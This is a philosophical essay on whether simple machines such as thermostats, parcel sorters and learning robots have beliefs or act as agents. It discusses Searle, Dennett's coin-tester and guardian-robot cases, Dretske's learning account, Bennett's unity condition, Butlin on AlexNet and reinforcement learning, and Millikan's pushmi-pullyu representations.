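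Simple machines have sensors, so the most relevant version of Searle's Chinese room for them puts the man inside a robot's head. Some of the symbols now come from a camera and others move the robot's arms and legs, but the man doesn't know this. We can imagine the fixed-rule sorter working the same way. A clerk receives a slip with an unfamiliar numeral, looks up the numeral in a table, and either pulls a lever or doesn't. He could do this for years without learning that the job involved parcels.

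However, this shows only that the clerk has no beliefs about parcels. McCarthy answered Searle by comparing the man in the room to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man understands no Chinese, but McCarthy thinks the process might, if it meets certain other conditions. Similarly, if anything at the depot believes that a parcel is heavy, it is the whole machine, including the scale. Searle replies that a robot's causal connections with the world are irrelevant unless some mind represents them, but someone who credits a thermostat with beliefs has already rejected that requirement.

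Many thermostats have no program. A strip of metal bends as the room cools and closes a switch. An argument about what programs can't do doesn't apply to such a device, so Searle has to say that it lacks the causal powers of a brain. He doesn't specify what those powers are, but he allows that Martians might have them despite being made of different stuff, and that people might one day build a machine that has them. So Searle denies that the thermostat has beliefs because it is the wrong kind of thing to have them, not because somebody made it.

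### A coin tester in Panama

In 1985 Dennett was discussing Jerry Fodor's draft chapter on how mental states can misrepresent the world. He suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a slug (a worthless disc that passes for a coin). Fodor immediately called the case irrelevant, because "John Searle is right about one thing; he's right about artifacts like that." Dennett (1988) argues in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that the case is relevant.

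Dennett describes an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. He calls it a "two-bitser", from the slang for 25 cents. When somebody inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a physical state, Q, which we might translate as "this is a genuine US quarter". No such mechanism is foolproof, and certain discs, which Dennett calls objects of kind K, also put the machine into state Q, by the same laws of physics as quarters do. If these discs became common, the owners would pay for a better tester, but while they are rare it isn't worth the money.

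According to Dennett, only the shared intentions of the people who design, build, own and use the machine make it a quarter detector, so that Q means "quarter" and not "quarter or object of kind K". If Q meant the latter, the machine would be right every time it accepted a slug.

Then somebody installs the machine in Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. They have a different design, but the machine doesn't examine that. It goes on working as before, except that different coins now count as mistakes:

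| What somebody inserts | State of the machine | In the US | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Q | correct | mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Q | mistake | correct |
| Object of kind K | Q | mistake | mistake |

Nothing inside the machine has changed, and it differs only in its history from one that the Panamanian government ordered specially. Dennett considers giving it a simple memory, a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years in America and that nobody resets. It is hard to see why that number should make accepting the first balboa a mistake.

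Dennett agrees with the philosopher Ruth Millikan that what the machine's first acceptance of a balboa means depends on whether somebody selected the machine for its new job. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect balboas, it detects the first one correctly. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody notices that the machine is useful and starts using it to detect balboas.

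Fodor and Searle can accept all of this. Saul Kripke, whom Dennett puts in the same camp, wrote in 1982 that whether a machine malfunctions depends on what its designer intended and is not a property of the machine as a physical object. They conclude that Q doesn't really mean anything, and that we are only discussing how best to talk about the machine.

Believers in original intentionality think that people are different from machines. Suppose Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. We then take him to a planet where, instead of horses, there are "schmorses", which only trained biologists can tell from horses. When Jones sees a schmorse, does he mistakenly believe that it is a horse, or correctly believe that it is a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality say there is a fact about what Jones really believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may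 be no such fact. In his view, we interpret Jones by the same rules as a coin tester, though Jones is much more sophisticated.

The example therefore supports the claim that the meaning of a simple machine's states depends on its users. But it doesn't show that our beliefs are any different, and Dennett uses a second story to argue that they aren't.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Your children will die before then, and you can't rely on more distant descendants, so you need a machine to protect the capsule and supply it with energy. Somebody may later want to put a motorway through a fixed installation, so you build a giant robot that carries the capsule inside it and can move away from danger and look for new sources of energy.

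You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have the same idea, it will have to compete or ally with their robots. It will derive further goals from the goal of preserving you, and some of its projects may last a century. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission and serve some other cause.

If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, this robot never really sees, decides or plans anything, and its states have meaning only because you built it to protect you. But Dennett points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes human beings similarly, as "survival machines" that natural selection designed to preserve our genes. If the robot's meanings are derived from your interests, then ours are derived from the interests of our genes. Dennett concludes that if you memorise a shopping list instead of writing it down, whatever stores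 the items in your brain has only derived meaning, just as the ink would have had.

This is a serious challenge to the premise that beliefs can't have derived meaning. If Dennett is right about us, anyone who keeps that premise has to say that people don't have beliefs either. Somebody who wants to keep both the premise and human beliefs needs to find a relevant difference between us and the robot. (Fred Dretske thought that learning could make the difference, and he allowed that the robot might acquire original intentionality in that way.)

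### Can natural selection replace a designer?

One obvious difference is that you have intentions about the year 2401, whereas genes don't intend anything and natural selection has no foresight. Dennett acknowledges the difficulty of explaining how the literal meaning of our thoughts can depend on the purposes of natural selection if those purposes are only metaphorical.

Dennett answers that selection can favour a trait for one reason and not another without anything representing that reason. Hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because of the sound they make. He even considers the lack of representation an advantage. If all meaning had to come from earlier meaning, we could never explain where it began, so it is better for the series of meanings to start from a process that doesn't represent anything.

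Dennett gives an example of how this could work. Many animals, from fish to humans, have special wiring for detecting patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical axis. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg asked what had this symmetry before there were churches and bridges, and the answer was mainly other animals facing the viewer. So the detector's signal means roughly "someone is looking at you", and an irrelevant symmetrical pattern causes a false alarm. The signal might mean more specifically "predator", or it might mean "predator, rival or mate". Dennett thinks there is no answer to which it means if what we can discover about the detector's function doesn't settle it.

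Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish reasons in this way. In *Against Darwinism*, he finds a tension between Darwinism and theories that are "intensional", meaning that the truth of their statements depends on how we describe a thing and not only on which thing it is. In *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, an exchange with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, he argues that if two traits always occur together, we can say that nature selected for one of them only if there are laws of selection or a mind that does the selecting. Harnad replies that "selected for" just means that a trait increases reproductive success in a given environment, and one of two linked traits can do this while the other makes no difference. This seems right about hearts, since an animal could live with a silent heart that pumped but not with a noisy one that didn't. Dennett replies in *Granny versus mother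 nature* that the beauty of Darwin's theory is that it explains how meaning can develop gradually from what has none.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, argues that if our intentionality is derived from natural selection, selection must at least help to explain why we have it. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection can explain why an individual has its traits. Elliott Sober argues that it can't, because it only eliminates individuals that lack them. Suppose an animal has two offspring, a female with a useful new trait and a male without it. The male dies, and the female passes the trait on to her daughter. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and her uncle's death seems irrelevant. Nanay is not convinced by Sober's argument, but points out that Dennett's works only if Sober is wrong.

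Nanay's main objection concerns functions. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because people designed corkscrews to do that. If a heart gets its function in a similar way, because past hearts were good at pumping blood, it has to be the same type of thing as those hearts. Nanay asks what makes it the same type.

- If the answer is its function, we have assumed what we wanted to explain.
- It can't be its shape, because a fish's heart is very different from a crocodile's, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
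- It can't be common descent, because an eagle's wing has the same ancestry as an ancient amphibian's foreleg.

Nanay thinks counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because we can't say what counts as recent without asking when the function changed. Nanay therefore concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that ours is not.

It may be possible to avoid this circle by asking what the hearts in a line of descent recently did that helped their owners to reproduce. We can answer that question about past effects without knowing the function of the present heart. But Nanay also makes a simpler point that is harder to answer. My shirt is white partly because I was careful not to spill coffee on it this morning, but its colour isn't derived from my carefulness. In the same way, natural selection might help to explain why we have thoughts without being the source of what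 they mean.

So Dennett hasn't shown that our thoughts have derived meaning in the way a coin tester's states do. But it would be hasty to infer that machines can't have beliefs, since origin may not be what matters for people or machines.

### Surroundings instead of origins

Jonathan Bennett takes this middle position in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He agrees with Dennett that we can't find out what an animal believes by examining the animal alone. What it believes depends partly on how it behaves, and would behave, in different environments. But Bennett doesn't think the content of its beliefs must also come from the purposes of something else. He points out that people were explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires centuries before anybody thought of evolution.

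Dennett appeals to purposes because without them it seems impossible to say when a creature is wrong. Bennett considers an animal that catches flies and sometimes catches a bit of bark that the wind blows past. It may think each time that it is getting a fly, and sometimes be wrong, or it may think only that it is getting something small and dark, and always be right. We could decide by asking why this behaviour evolved, but Bennett suggests looking first at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in several other ways and passes up all other chances to eat bark, we have evidence that it wants flies, and we can then say that it was wrong about the bark.

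We can't do the same for a coin tester, because nothing else it does shows which coins it is after. Bennett accepts that only the owners' wishes could make any of its states a mistake. But he thinks we can say that it makes no mistakes without having to say the same about animals.

Bennett also denies that the coin tester has even the bare outline of beliefs and desires, since it has no plausible goal. Unlike a thermostat, which does something to warm the room, the coin tester does nothing to get coins. If its goal were to get rid of drinks, any disc that released one would be equally good, and accepting a slug wouldn't be a mistake. He adds that the owners' wishes are a poor analogy for evolution. Those wishes can change what counts as a mistake during the machine's lifetime, but the facts about how an animal evolved don't change during its life.

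Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that he deliberately chose a mechanism so simple that nobody would argue about what to say about it. He holds that his opponents must justify using different principles in more complicated cases. He doubts that Bennett has done this, because where one theorist sees an animal trying to get food, another may see only separate reactions to different stimuli.

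But Dennett's own account of real patterns seems to support Bennett. Each time the animal finds another way to catch a fly, a list of its reactions gets longer, while the explanation "it wants flies" stays the same length and may have led us to expect the new behaviour. Bennett does think we need some reason to trust such predictions, and that either evolution or learning can provide one.

### What makes the sorter's output a mistake?

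When the depot's scale reads 2 kg too high, a 4 kg parcel gives a reading of 6 kg and goes to lane B. On Fodor and Searle's view, this is a mistake only because the people at the depot wanted lane B for parcels over 5 kg. Suppose they now decide to charge extra for parcels over 3 kg. The manager notices that the faulty machine already divides parcels at that weight, so she leaves the scale as it is. The next 4 kg parcel also goes to lane B, which is now the correct lane for it.

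The manager has done to the sorter what the franchise-holder did to the coin tester. It would be very strange to say that the sorter had a false belief about the first parcel and a true one about the second just because the depot changed its prices. So the second premise of the argument from derived intentionality looks correct for the sorter.

Dennett could agree that the depot's purposes determine which outputs are mistakes, but he would deny that this makes the sorter's states different in kind from ours. He would add that those purposes may not settle every case. If half the staff start using lane B for parcels over 3 kg while the others keep to the old rule, there may be no fact about whether the 4 kg parcel is in the wrong lane.

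Bennett would look at what else the sorter does, but the statement "whenever the reading is above 5 kg, the arm moves" covers all of its behaviour, so we have no reason to credit it with any belief, true or false. We can still say that it failed to do its job. This description seems the most accurate, since it explains what went wrong without attributing anything extra to the machine.

The thermostat is a harder case, because Bennett allows that it has the bare outline of beliefs and desires. If a child holds a candle under it in a cold room, the heating goes off. We could say that the thermostat is wrong about the room, or that it is right about the air around its sensor. It has only one way of acting and one source of information, so its behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. To call this a mistake, we have to mention that people use thermostats to keep rooms warm.

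A tidying robot could give us better evidence. Suppose it reaches for a bottle that is really a reflection in a glass door. When its gripper hits the glass, it looks from another angle, finds the real bottle behind the robot and stands that upright. It then stops reaching for the reflection. We now have good reason to say, without asking its owner, that it was after a bottle and was wrong about where the bottle was. Searle would still call it an "ingenious mechanical dummy" if a program controlled it, but that objection is about whether programs can produce minds, not about who decides what counts as a mistake. The owner may be the reason the robot looks for bottles, but the owner's wishes don't determine where the bottle is.

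## The case that belief and action require learning

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that computers, however sophisticated, lack something that every rational agent has. Unlike Searle, he thought he could say what it was and that a machine might acquire it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he argued that a state is a belief only if it came to control behaviour because of what it indicates about the world, and that this happens through learning. On this account, a machine could have beliefs only after it had learned, not when it was first built.

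### What a coin's value does in a vending machine

A drinks machine releases a can when somebody inserts a quarter because of the coin's size, weight and metal. The coin is also worth 25 cents, but its value has no effect on the mechanism, so a slug can work just as well. Dretske worried that what a belief is about might be like the coin's value. *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of lecture notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, gives the example of somebody who believes that the cat is on the mat and steps elsewhere. The belief has biochemical properties, and it is also about a cat. If only the biochemistry moves the person's legs, what the belief is about seems to make no difference.

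Dretske also mentions a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant nothing. In *Explaining Behavior*, he tried to show that beliefs are different because their meaning helps explain what they cause. In a later paper, quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he held that any theory that gives meaning no causal role "can be rejected at the outset". Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, thinks the worry is misplaced, because even though our states could have had the same effects without their meanings, it doesn't follow that the meanings have no causal role.

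The fixed-rule sorter shows why the worry is at least natural. To the staff, a reading of 6 means a heavy parcel, but the arm responds to an electrical signal and would move the same way if the staff took the reading to mean the postage due. Searle and Fodor object that such a meaning is borrowed. Dretske argues that, whether or not it is borrowed, the meaning has no effect on what happens inside the machine.

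### Indicators, functions and red pellets

Dretske accepted that even a cheap compass has a very undemanding kind of original intentionality, since what it indicates depends on the earth's magnetic field and not on its owner. On his definition, as given in Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993), a state S indicates that something is F if the probability that it is F, given S and certain fixed background conditions, is one. An indicator therefore can't be wrong. If a short circuit makes a doorbell ring, the ring doesn't indicate that somebody is pressing the button, so it isn't a false indication.

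Dretske adds functions to his account to explain how beliefs can be wrong. A state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. Stich (1990) explains in *Building Belief* that the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature by this standard. But a designer gave the strip its function, and a belief has to acquire its function within the system's own history.

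Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states what this requires as three conditions. For an output of type B to be an action:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in R-states.
3. This learning happens partly because R-states correlate with E.

A particular output is then an action if an R-state causes it through the connection that learning established, and a system is an agent if it performs actions.

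Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system goes into a certain state when a red pellet is in view, but at first this state has no special connection with pecking. The bird explores, pecks at various things, and finds that red pellets taste good. After a while the visual state causes it to peck. The connection formed because the state occurred when red pellets were in view. If it had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would not have led to anything worth eating. Dretske says the bird now believes there are red pellets in front of it, and that eating them is an action.

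Dretske identifies a pure desire for a stimulus with a tendency to build connections of this kind whenever the result is that stimulus. In the bird's case, the stimulus is palatable food. So on his account, desire steers the learning that produces beliefs.

### Why the heating comes on, and not the washing machine

Dretske distinguishes *triggering causes* from *structuring causes*. Ludwig's thermostat turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause because it sets the process off. A structuring cause explains why one event leads to another. Here it is the person who wired the thermostat to the heater, which explains why a fall in temperature turns on the heater and not the washing machine. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers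 the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the program are the structuring causes.

Human behaviour has structuring causes too. When a queen enters a room and a duke stands up, her entrance triggers his behaviour. We can also ask why seeing a queen makes him stand up instead of whistling, and Dretske thinks we are always asking something like this when we ask for a person's reasons. We want to explain the whole process in which an internal state C causes a movement M. Nerves and muscles can explain each occurrence of M, while the meaning of C explains why C causes M. The two explanations are compatible because they answer different questions.

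Dretske hopes to show in this way that what a state indicates can help explain behavior, as the value of the money in the vending machine cannot. The bird's visual state came to cause pecking partly because it indicated red pellets. What a thermostat's metal strip indicates explains its wiring only through the designer's opinion of the strip. A designer who wrongly believed that the strip bent with the temperature, when it really bent with the humidity, would still have wired it to the heater. By contrast, if the bird's visual state had not gone with red pellets, the connection to pecking would probably never have formed, whatever anybody thought about it.

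*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that the English word "because" misled Dretske. Dutch has several words for it. *Doordat* suits the sentence about the thermostat but makes the duke sound like an automaton. *Aangezien* suits the duke but not the thermostat, because it suggests that somebody considered what to do. This is good evidence that people regard the two cases as different, but weak evidence that reasons aren't causes. Dretske also thinks the cases differ, and he could say that the Dutch words mark the difference between a wired-in response and one that depends on the duke's beliefs.

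### Why should learning count?

Dennett asks why the connection between a state and a piece of behaviour has to come from learning when evolution or design could establish it. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll other eggs out of the nest before it has had time to learn to do so. Its ancestors survived partly because the state that starts the rolling occurred when rival eggs were present. Dennett argues that if trial and error within one lifetime can give a state its meaning, so can trial and error over the lifetime of a species.

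Dretske accepted the consequence for the cuckoo. He wrote to Dennett that he didn't think there were, or could be, innate beliefs, because we use beliefs and desires to explain patterns of behaviour an organism acquired during its life. This is consistent, but it mostly restates his theory. He has a better reply if Sober is right about what natural selection can explain. Selection would then explain why there are so many egg-rolling cuckoos but not why this cuckoo rolls eggs, whereas learning does explain why this bird pecks at red pellets.

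That reply doesn't work against design, because a designer can explain why a particular thermostat turns on the heating. Butlin considers two answers. The first is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discussed in 1999. Its flowers change colour at the height of summer, so it must have an internal state that corresponds to the season and causes the change. Butlin finds it unappealing to call either one an agent, but admits that this answer is unsatisfying. It wouldn't trouble McCarthy, who attributed three beliefs to the thermostat.

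Butlin's other answer is that an agent should have some autonomy, in the sense used in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. An autonomous system doesn't depend entirely on what its designers knew. This fits the example of the strip that really measures humidity. An untaught thermostat will keep acting on its designer's mistake for as long as it works, whereas a bird that pecked at the wrong things would soon change its habits. I think this is the best case for Dretske's requirement, though it supports something slightly different from what he says. It shows the value of being able to learn, and a system that learned once but can't learn any more will repeat its mistakes just as the thermostat does.

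Dretske needs a period when the state is still acquiring its meaning and a later one when the meaning is fixed, because the state can be wrong only once its meaning is fixed. Fodor raised a practical objection, asking whether anything marks the end of the first period. The objection is fair for animals, but the trained sorter's learning has a fairly clear end, when the engineers freeze the numbers and put the machine to work.

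### Does the meaning do any work, even in the bird?

Ludwig thinks that Dretske's account fails by its own standards. The visual state acquires the function of indicating red pellets only when it comes to cause pecking, so neither that function nor the meaning it gives the state can explain why the state causes pecking. The explanation is that the state occurred with red pellets in the past.

One could reply that citing the meaning is a way of referring to the earlier correlation, which did shape the behaviour. Ludwig finds this implausible, and asks why we wouldn't just mention the correlation. On this reply, the bird still seems to have a better claim to belief than the vending machine, since the fact that shaped its behaviour also gives its internal state its meaning. But Dretske required meaning itself to be a cause, and it is doubtful that his account meets that requirement.

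Ludwig also points out that a belief has no typical effect. If I believe you have insulted me, I may return the insult, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. It is hard to see how training could attach such a belief to any one kind of movement. This is a serious problem for a theory of human belief, but much less serious for a theory of a sorter's states, because each state always leads to the same output.

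His remaining objection rests on an intuition. If you became convinced that somebody had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what they did by their reasons, although they had no past in which to learn anything. Butlin accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Machines raise a more realistic version of the problem. Once the depot has trained one sorter, it can copy the numbers into a hundred more. The copies have never learned anything themselves, and it would be odd if only the original had beliefs. A defender of Dretske could count the original's training as part of each copy's history, but it would then be harder to explain why the history of the cuckoo's ancestors doesn't count as part of the cuckoo's.

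Stich doubts that learning can settle what a state is about. He describes a rat that learns to press a bar when a light comes on. The switch that turns on the light also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's internal state therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich sees no way to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating. The trained sorter could have the same problem. If nearly all the heavy parcels in its training set were also large, its training would not settle whether the state that moves its arm is about weight or size.

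### AlexNet and the pandas

Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument, but he thinks Dretske's three conditions are too easy to meet, because an image classifier meets them.

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns a probability to each category for a given image. The training procedure then uses the correct label to adjust the strengths of the network's connections, making the right answer slightly more likely. After many images, a pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training preserved this causal link because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, and by Dretske's standard it acts on the belief that there is a panda in the picture.

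Butlin rejects the conclusion that AlexNet is an agent, because it doesn't pursue any goal. It has a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent. Dretske might not have welcomed the conclusion either, since he wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent. Butlin finds that remark surprising because Dretske had already discussed learning in networks.

Dretske may be able to avoid the result. On his full account, desire is a tendency to form connections that lead to a certain stimulus. The bird gets food because it pecked, but AlexNet gets the correct label whatever it answers, so its outputs don't bring it anything it could want. One could conclude that AlexNet has beliefs of a sort but no desires. Butlin's amendment would then look less like a rejection of Dretske's theory than a way to restore a part that the three conditions leave out.

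### How credit travels backwards

AlexNet's training is an example of *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. The system's outputs don't affect its inputs, so calling one picture a panda doesn't change which picture comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, the system receives a numerical reward after each output but isn't told what it should have done. Its output also helps determine its next input. To do well, it has to learn to reach situations that offer large rewards, even if the steps leading there bring none.

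Butlin's main example is DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. After each action it corrects its estimate in the direction of the *temporal-difference error*:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and a′ is the action that looks best from there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive if things turned out better than the old estimate.

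Suppose that a tidying robot learns in this way. A bottle has fallen over behind a chair. Driving round the chair earns nothing, but standing the bottle up earns 10 points and ends the attempt. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot corrects each estimate by half of the error. On its first two attempts it happens to drive round the chair and then stand the bottle up:

| Attempt | Action | R | γQ(s′, a′) | Old Q(s, a) | Error | New Q(s, a) |
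|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive round the chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Stand the bottle up | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Drive round the chair | 0 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | Stand the bottle up | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

On the second attempt, driving round the chair gains value because it leads to a place where the robot can stand the bottle up, even though the drive itself has still never earned a point. Suppose the robot could instead pick up a nearby sock for 1 point, which would also end the attempt. A system that learned only about immediate rewards would go for the sock. This system already assigns the drive round the chair a value of 2.25, so it will prefer the bottle.

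Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and treats it as the mark of agency. On his view, a system is an agent if and only if it has come to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive in this way if it uses information about how outputs lead to new inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Such systems also have goals, in a sense that applies to the whole system and not just to its parts, though Butlin doesn't claim that they have a goal in mind, as a person might.

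Several kinds of system fail the test. A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied fails because it hasn't learned anything. A system that learns which of several levers pays best does learn from rewards, but pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next, so it has no later opportunities to exploit. Language models trained only to predict the next word also fail, because their outputs during training don't affect what they read next. Butlin notes that developers sometimes then train such models with rewards, and he describes how a chatbot that could predict and evaluate how a conversation will go might choose its words as a means to an end.

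The most awkward case for this view is a mimic. If we record what a reward-trained system does in every situation, we can use supervised learning to train a second system to do the same. Butlin says that only the first is an agent, because the mimic's training took no account of where its actions would lead. He rejects theories based only on present causes because he says they have trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, neither of which does much reasoning before it produces an output. But DQN contains estimates of how much reward will follow each action, and AlexNet does not. A theory that required such estimates could distinguish the two without relying on how they were trained. It could also rule out as an agent a mimic that had learned only which action goes with which situation.

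### Which of the four machines has learned to act?

The fixed-rule sorter has learned nothing, so it has no beliefs on Dretske's account and performs no actions on either Dretske's or Butlin's. The same is true of the thermostat. Unlike AlexNet's outputs, the thermostat's outputs affect its later inputs, but it never changes how it responds to them. If somebody mistakenly wired it to a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep cooling a cold room.

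The two philosophers disagree about the trained sorter. Its internal state came to control the arm because it occurred with the parcels that staff had labelled "B". Staff decided which parcels belonged in that group, but they didn't choose the state, and training would have changed the connection if the state had occurred with something else. By the three conditions, the sorter believes something about the parcel and acts on that belief. Butlin denies that it acts, because its training compared each output with a label and ignored what happened next. Giving it points for each correct lane wouldn't answer this objection, since the lane it chooses for one parcel has no effect on the next parcel.

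For both philosophers, whether the tidying robot is an agent depends on how it acquired its skills, so two robots could tidy the same room in the same way and only one of them would be acting. If engineers programmed every routine and supplied the model it plans with, neither philosopher would count it as an agent, however well it performed. If it learned from rewards, both would, and Butlin thinks it would remain an agent even after its engineers had switched off further learning.

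These verdicts affect which of the four claims we can hold together. Dretske keeps the claim that a thermostat is not an intentional agent by denying that it has beliefs. He can't do this for the trained sorter, because the history that gives it a belief also makes its output an action. Butlin's stricter test would allow us to say that the trained sorter has a belief but is not an agent, although he doesn't discuss whether classifiers have beliefs. His test would not allow us to say this about a robot that has learned to drive round a chair because there is a bottle behind it.

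## What makes an internal state a belief and not just a signal

A doorbell's ring carries the information that somebody is at the door, but nobody thinks the doorbell believes it, so a belief has to be more than a signal. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes, and so they disagree about which of the four machines have beliefs. If two tidying robots behave alike but only one learned its skills, Dretske would say that only the one that learned has beliefs. Most other philosophers look at what a state does now, however it came about.

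### One rule, or many ways of getting food

Jonathan Bennett looks at the whole pattern of a thing's behaviour. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, considers a thermostat that we might describe as trying to keep a room at about 68 degrees Fahrenheit. We could also say that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. This covers everything that we wanted to explain by the thermostat's beliefs and goals, without mentioning either. Bennett concludes that the explanation in terms of beliefs is false, however stimulating philosophers may find it. He allows such explanations only if they meet what he calls the *unity condition*, which has two parts:

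- There is a class of episodes in which the system did what it did because it thought this was the way to get a certain kind of thing, G.
- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the same class of episodes.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes an animal that doesn't qualify as having beliefs. Whenever it detects a certain chemical, it waves its tentacles and draws them in to its mouth. This may well get it food, but every episode involves the same kind of stimulus and the same kind of movement, so we gain nothing by adding that the animal thinks there is food nearby.

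An animal might run, dig, climb, swim or keep still, depending on what it sees, hears and smells. No single smell, sound or movement occurs in all these episodes. The situations are alike only in that the animal can do something to get food, and the movements only in that they tend to get it. Without mentioning food, we would have no reason to group the episodes together. In Bennett's terms, the inputs belong to an *evidential* kind rather than a *sensory* one, and the outputs to an *instrumental* kind rather than a *motor* one.

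Animals make mistakes, so this account needs an amendment. Suppose the animal digs where there is no food. To its senses, the spot may closely resemble places where digging does produce food. Bennett calls those places the "comparison set", and says that the animal moves in a way that would probably bring it food if its surroundings belonged to that set. We can then say the animal falsely believed there was food there.

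We could explain any behavior by beliefs if nothing limited which beliefs and desires we attributed. We could say that an animal climbs a tree because it wants food and thinks the top of the tree is edible, or because it wants to get warm and thinks there is a fire up there. Bennett (1990) points out in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that if we can invent a new belief and desire for every episode, none of them explains anything. We have to assume that the animal's desires are fairly stable and that its beliefs depend in some regular way on what it senses.

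A good explanation of this kind lets us make predictions that would be hard to make otherwise. Suppose a physiologist can calculate roughly how an animal will move when a predator appears. She can predict climbing movements near a tree, but not whether the animal will grip tightly enough to stay in it. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape can predict that it will improve its chances of escaping, but not whether it will climb or lie still. Bennett thinks neither prediction is better, because they serve different interests.

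Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's view, a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no beliefs about them. Bennett replies that the creature may have beliefs if many different clues trigger the movement, but he finds it quite natural to deny this if only a single kind of stimulus does. For example, we might suppose that a chameleon wants a fly and thinks that flicking out its tongue will catch it. Many of us would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if we then learned that a simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's direction.

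The fixed-rule sorter and the thermostat fail because one short rule covers everything each of them does. A tidying robot may pass if it can find fallen bottles by sight or by the sound of their falling, and can reach them by driving round a chair, pushing the chair aside or stretching an arm over it. We can then predict that it will get a bottle upright, even if we don't know how it will do so.

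If the robot's program consists of many different links between sensor readings and movements, it isn't a single rule of the kind Bennett has in mind, even though a sceptic could call it the one mechanism behind everything the robot does. The links are alike only in that they tend to leave bottles standing. Bennett also wants a reason to expect such a pattern to continue in new situations. Evolution or learning would provide one, and he remarks in passing that one form of special creation would too. The robot has a creator, who gave it these routines because they tidy things up.

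The trained sorter is harder to classify. If its classifier uses a camera, thousands of different images can lead to the same push of the arm, and the shortest description of what they share may be that they show parcels of the sort that staff labelled "B". Bennett accepts variety in the inputs alone, but he also requires a goal. The sorter probably doesn't have one, since it would keep pushing parcels towards lane B even if the lane were blocked.

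Without the unity condition, we can ascribe beliefs to any device with a trigger, but this will usually just restate the rule the device follows. Keeping the condition makes belief a matter of degree, as Bennett accepts. We also can't use the condition to determine which of a system's states are beliefs. A robot that meets it will still contain measurements of wheel slip and battery voltage, and we need another criterion to decide whether those are beliefs too.

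### Describing and commanding at once

When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, says that the call both describes and directs. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it means something like "come here now and eat". This works only if there is food where the hen is, so the call also means "here's food now". Millikan names representations that do both after the pushmi-pullyu, an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. She assumes that the call leads directly to the running, without the chick first forming a belief about the food, consulting its desire to eat and drawing a conclusion.

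Millikan argues that the call is more primitive than a belief or a command, rather than a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure directive only by combining it with facts, so using either requires at least simple practical inference. Storing information that has no immediate use, or representing a goal that one doesn't yet know how to reach, is also a relatively advanced ability. Millikan expects that beliefs and desires evolved later, as more specialised states. People may still use pushmi-pullyu representations. For example, an adult who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing what people do and telling the child what to do.

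One kind of frost guard is a simple thermostat that the factory has fixed at 5 °C. When the air cools to that temperature, a metal strip closes a contact, which turns on the heater. We could translate the closed contact as "too cold, so heat", but the device has no separate states for "too cold" and "heat". On Millikan's account, the contact can represent or misrepresent the cold, but we can't find a belief in it separate from the command.

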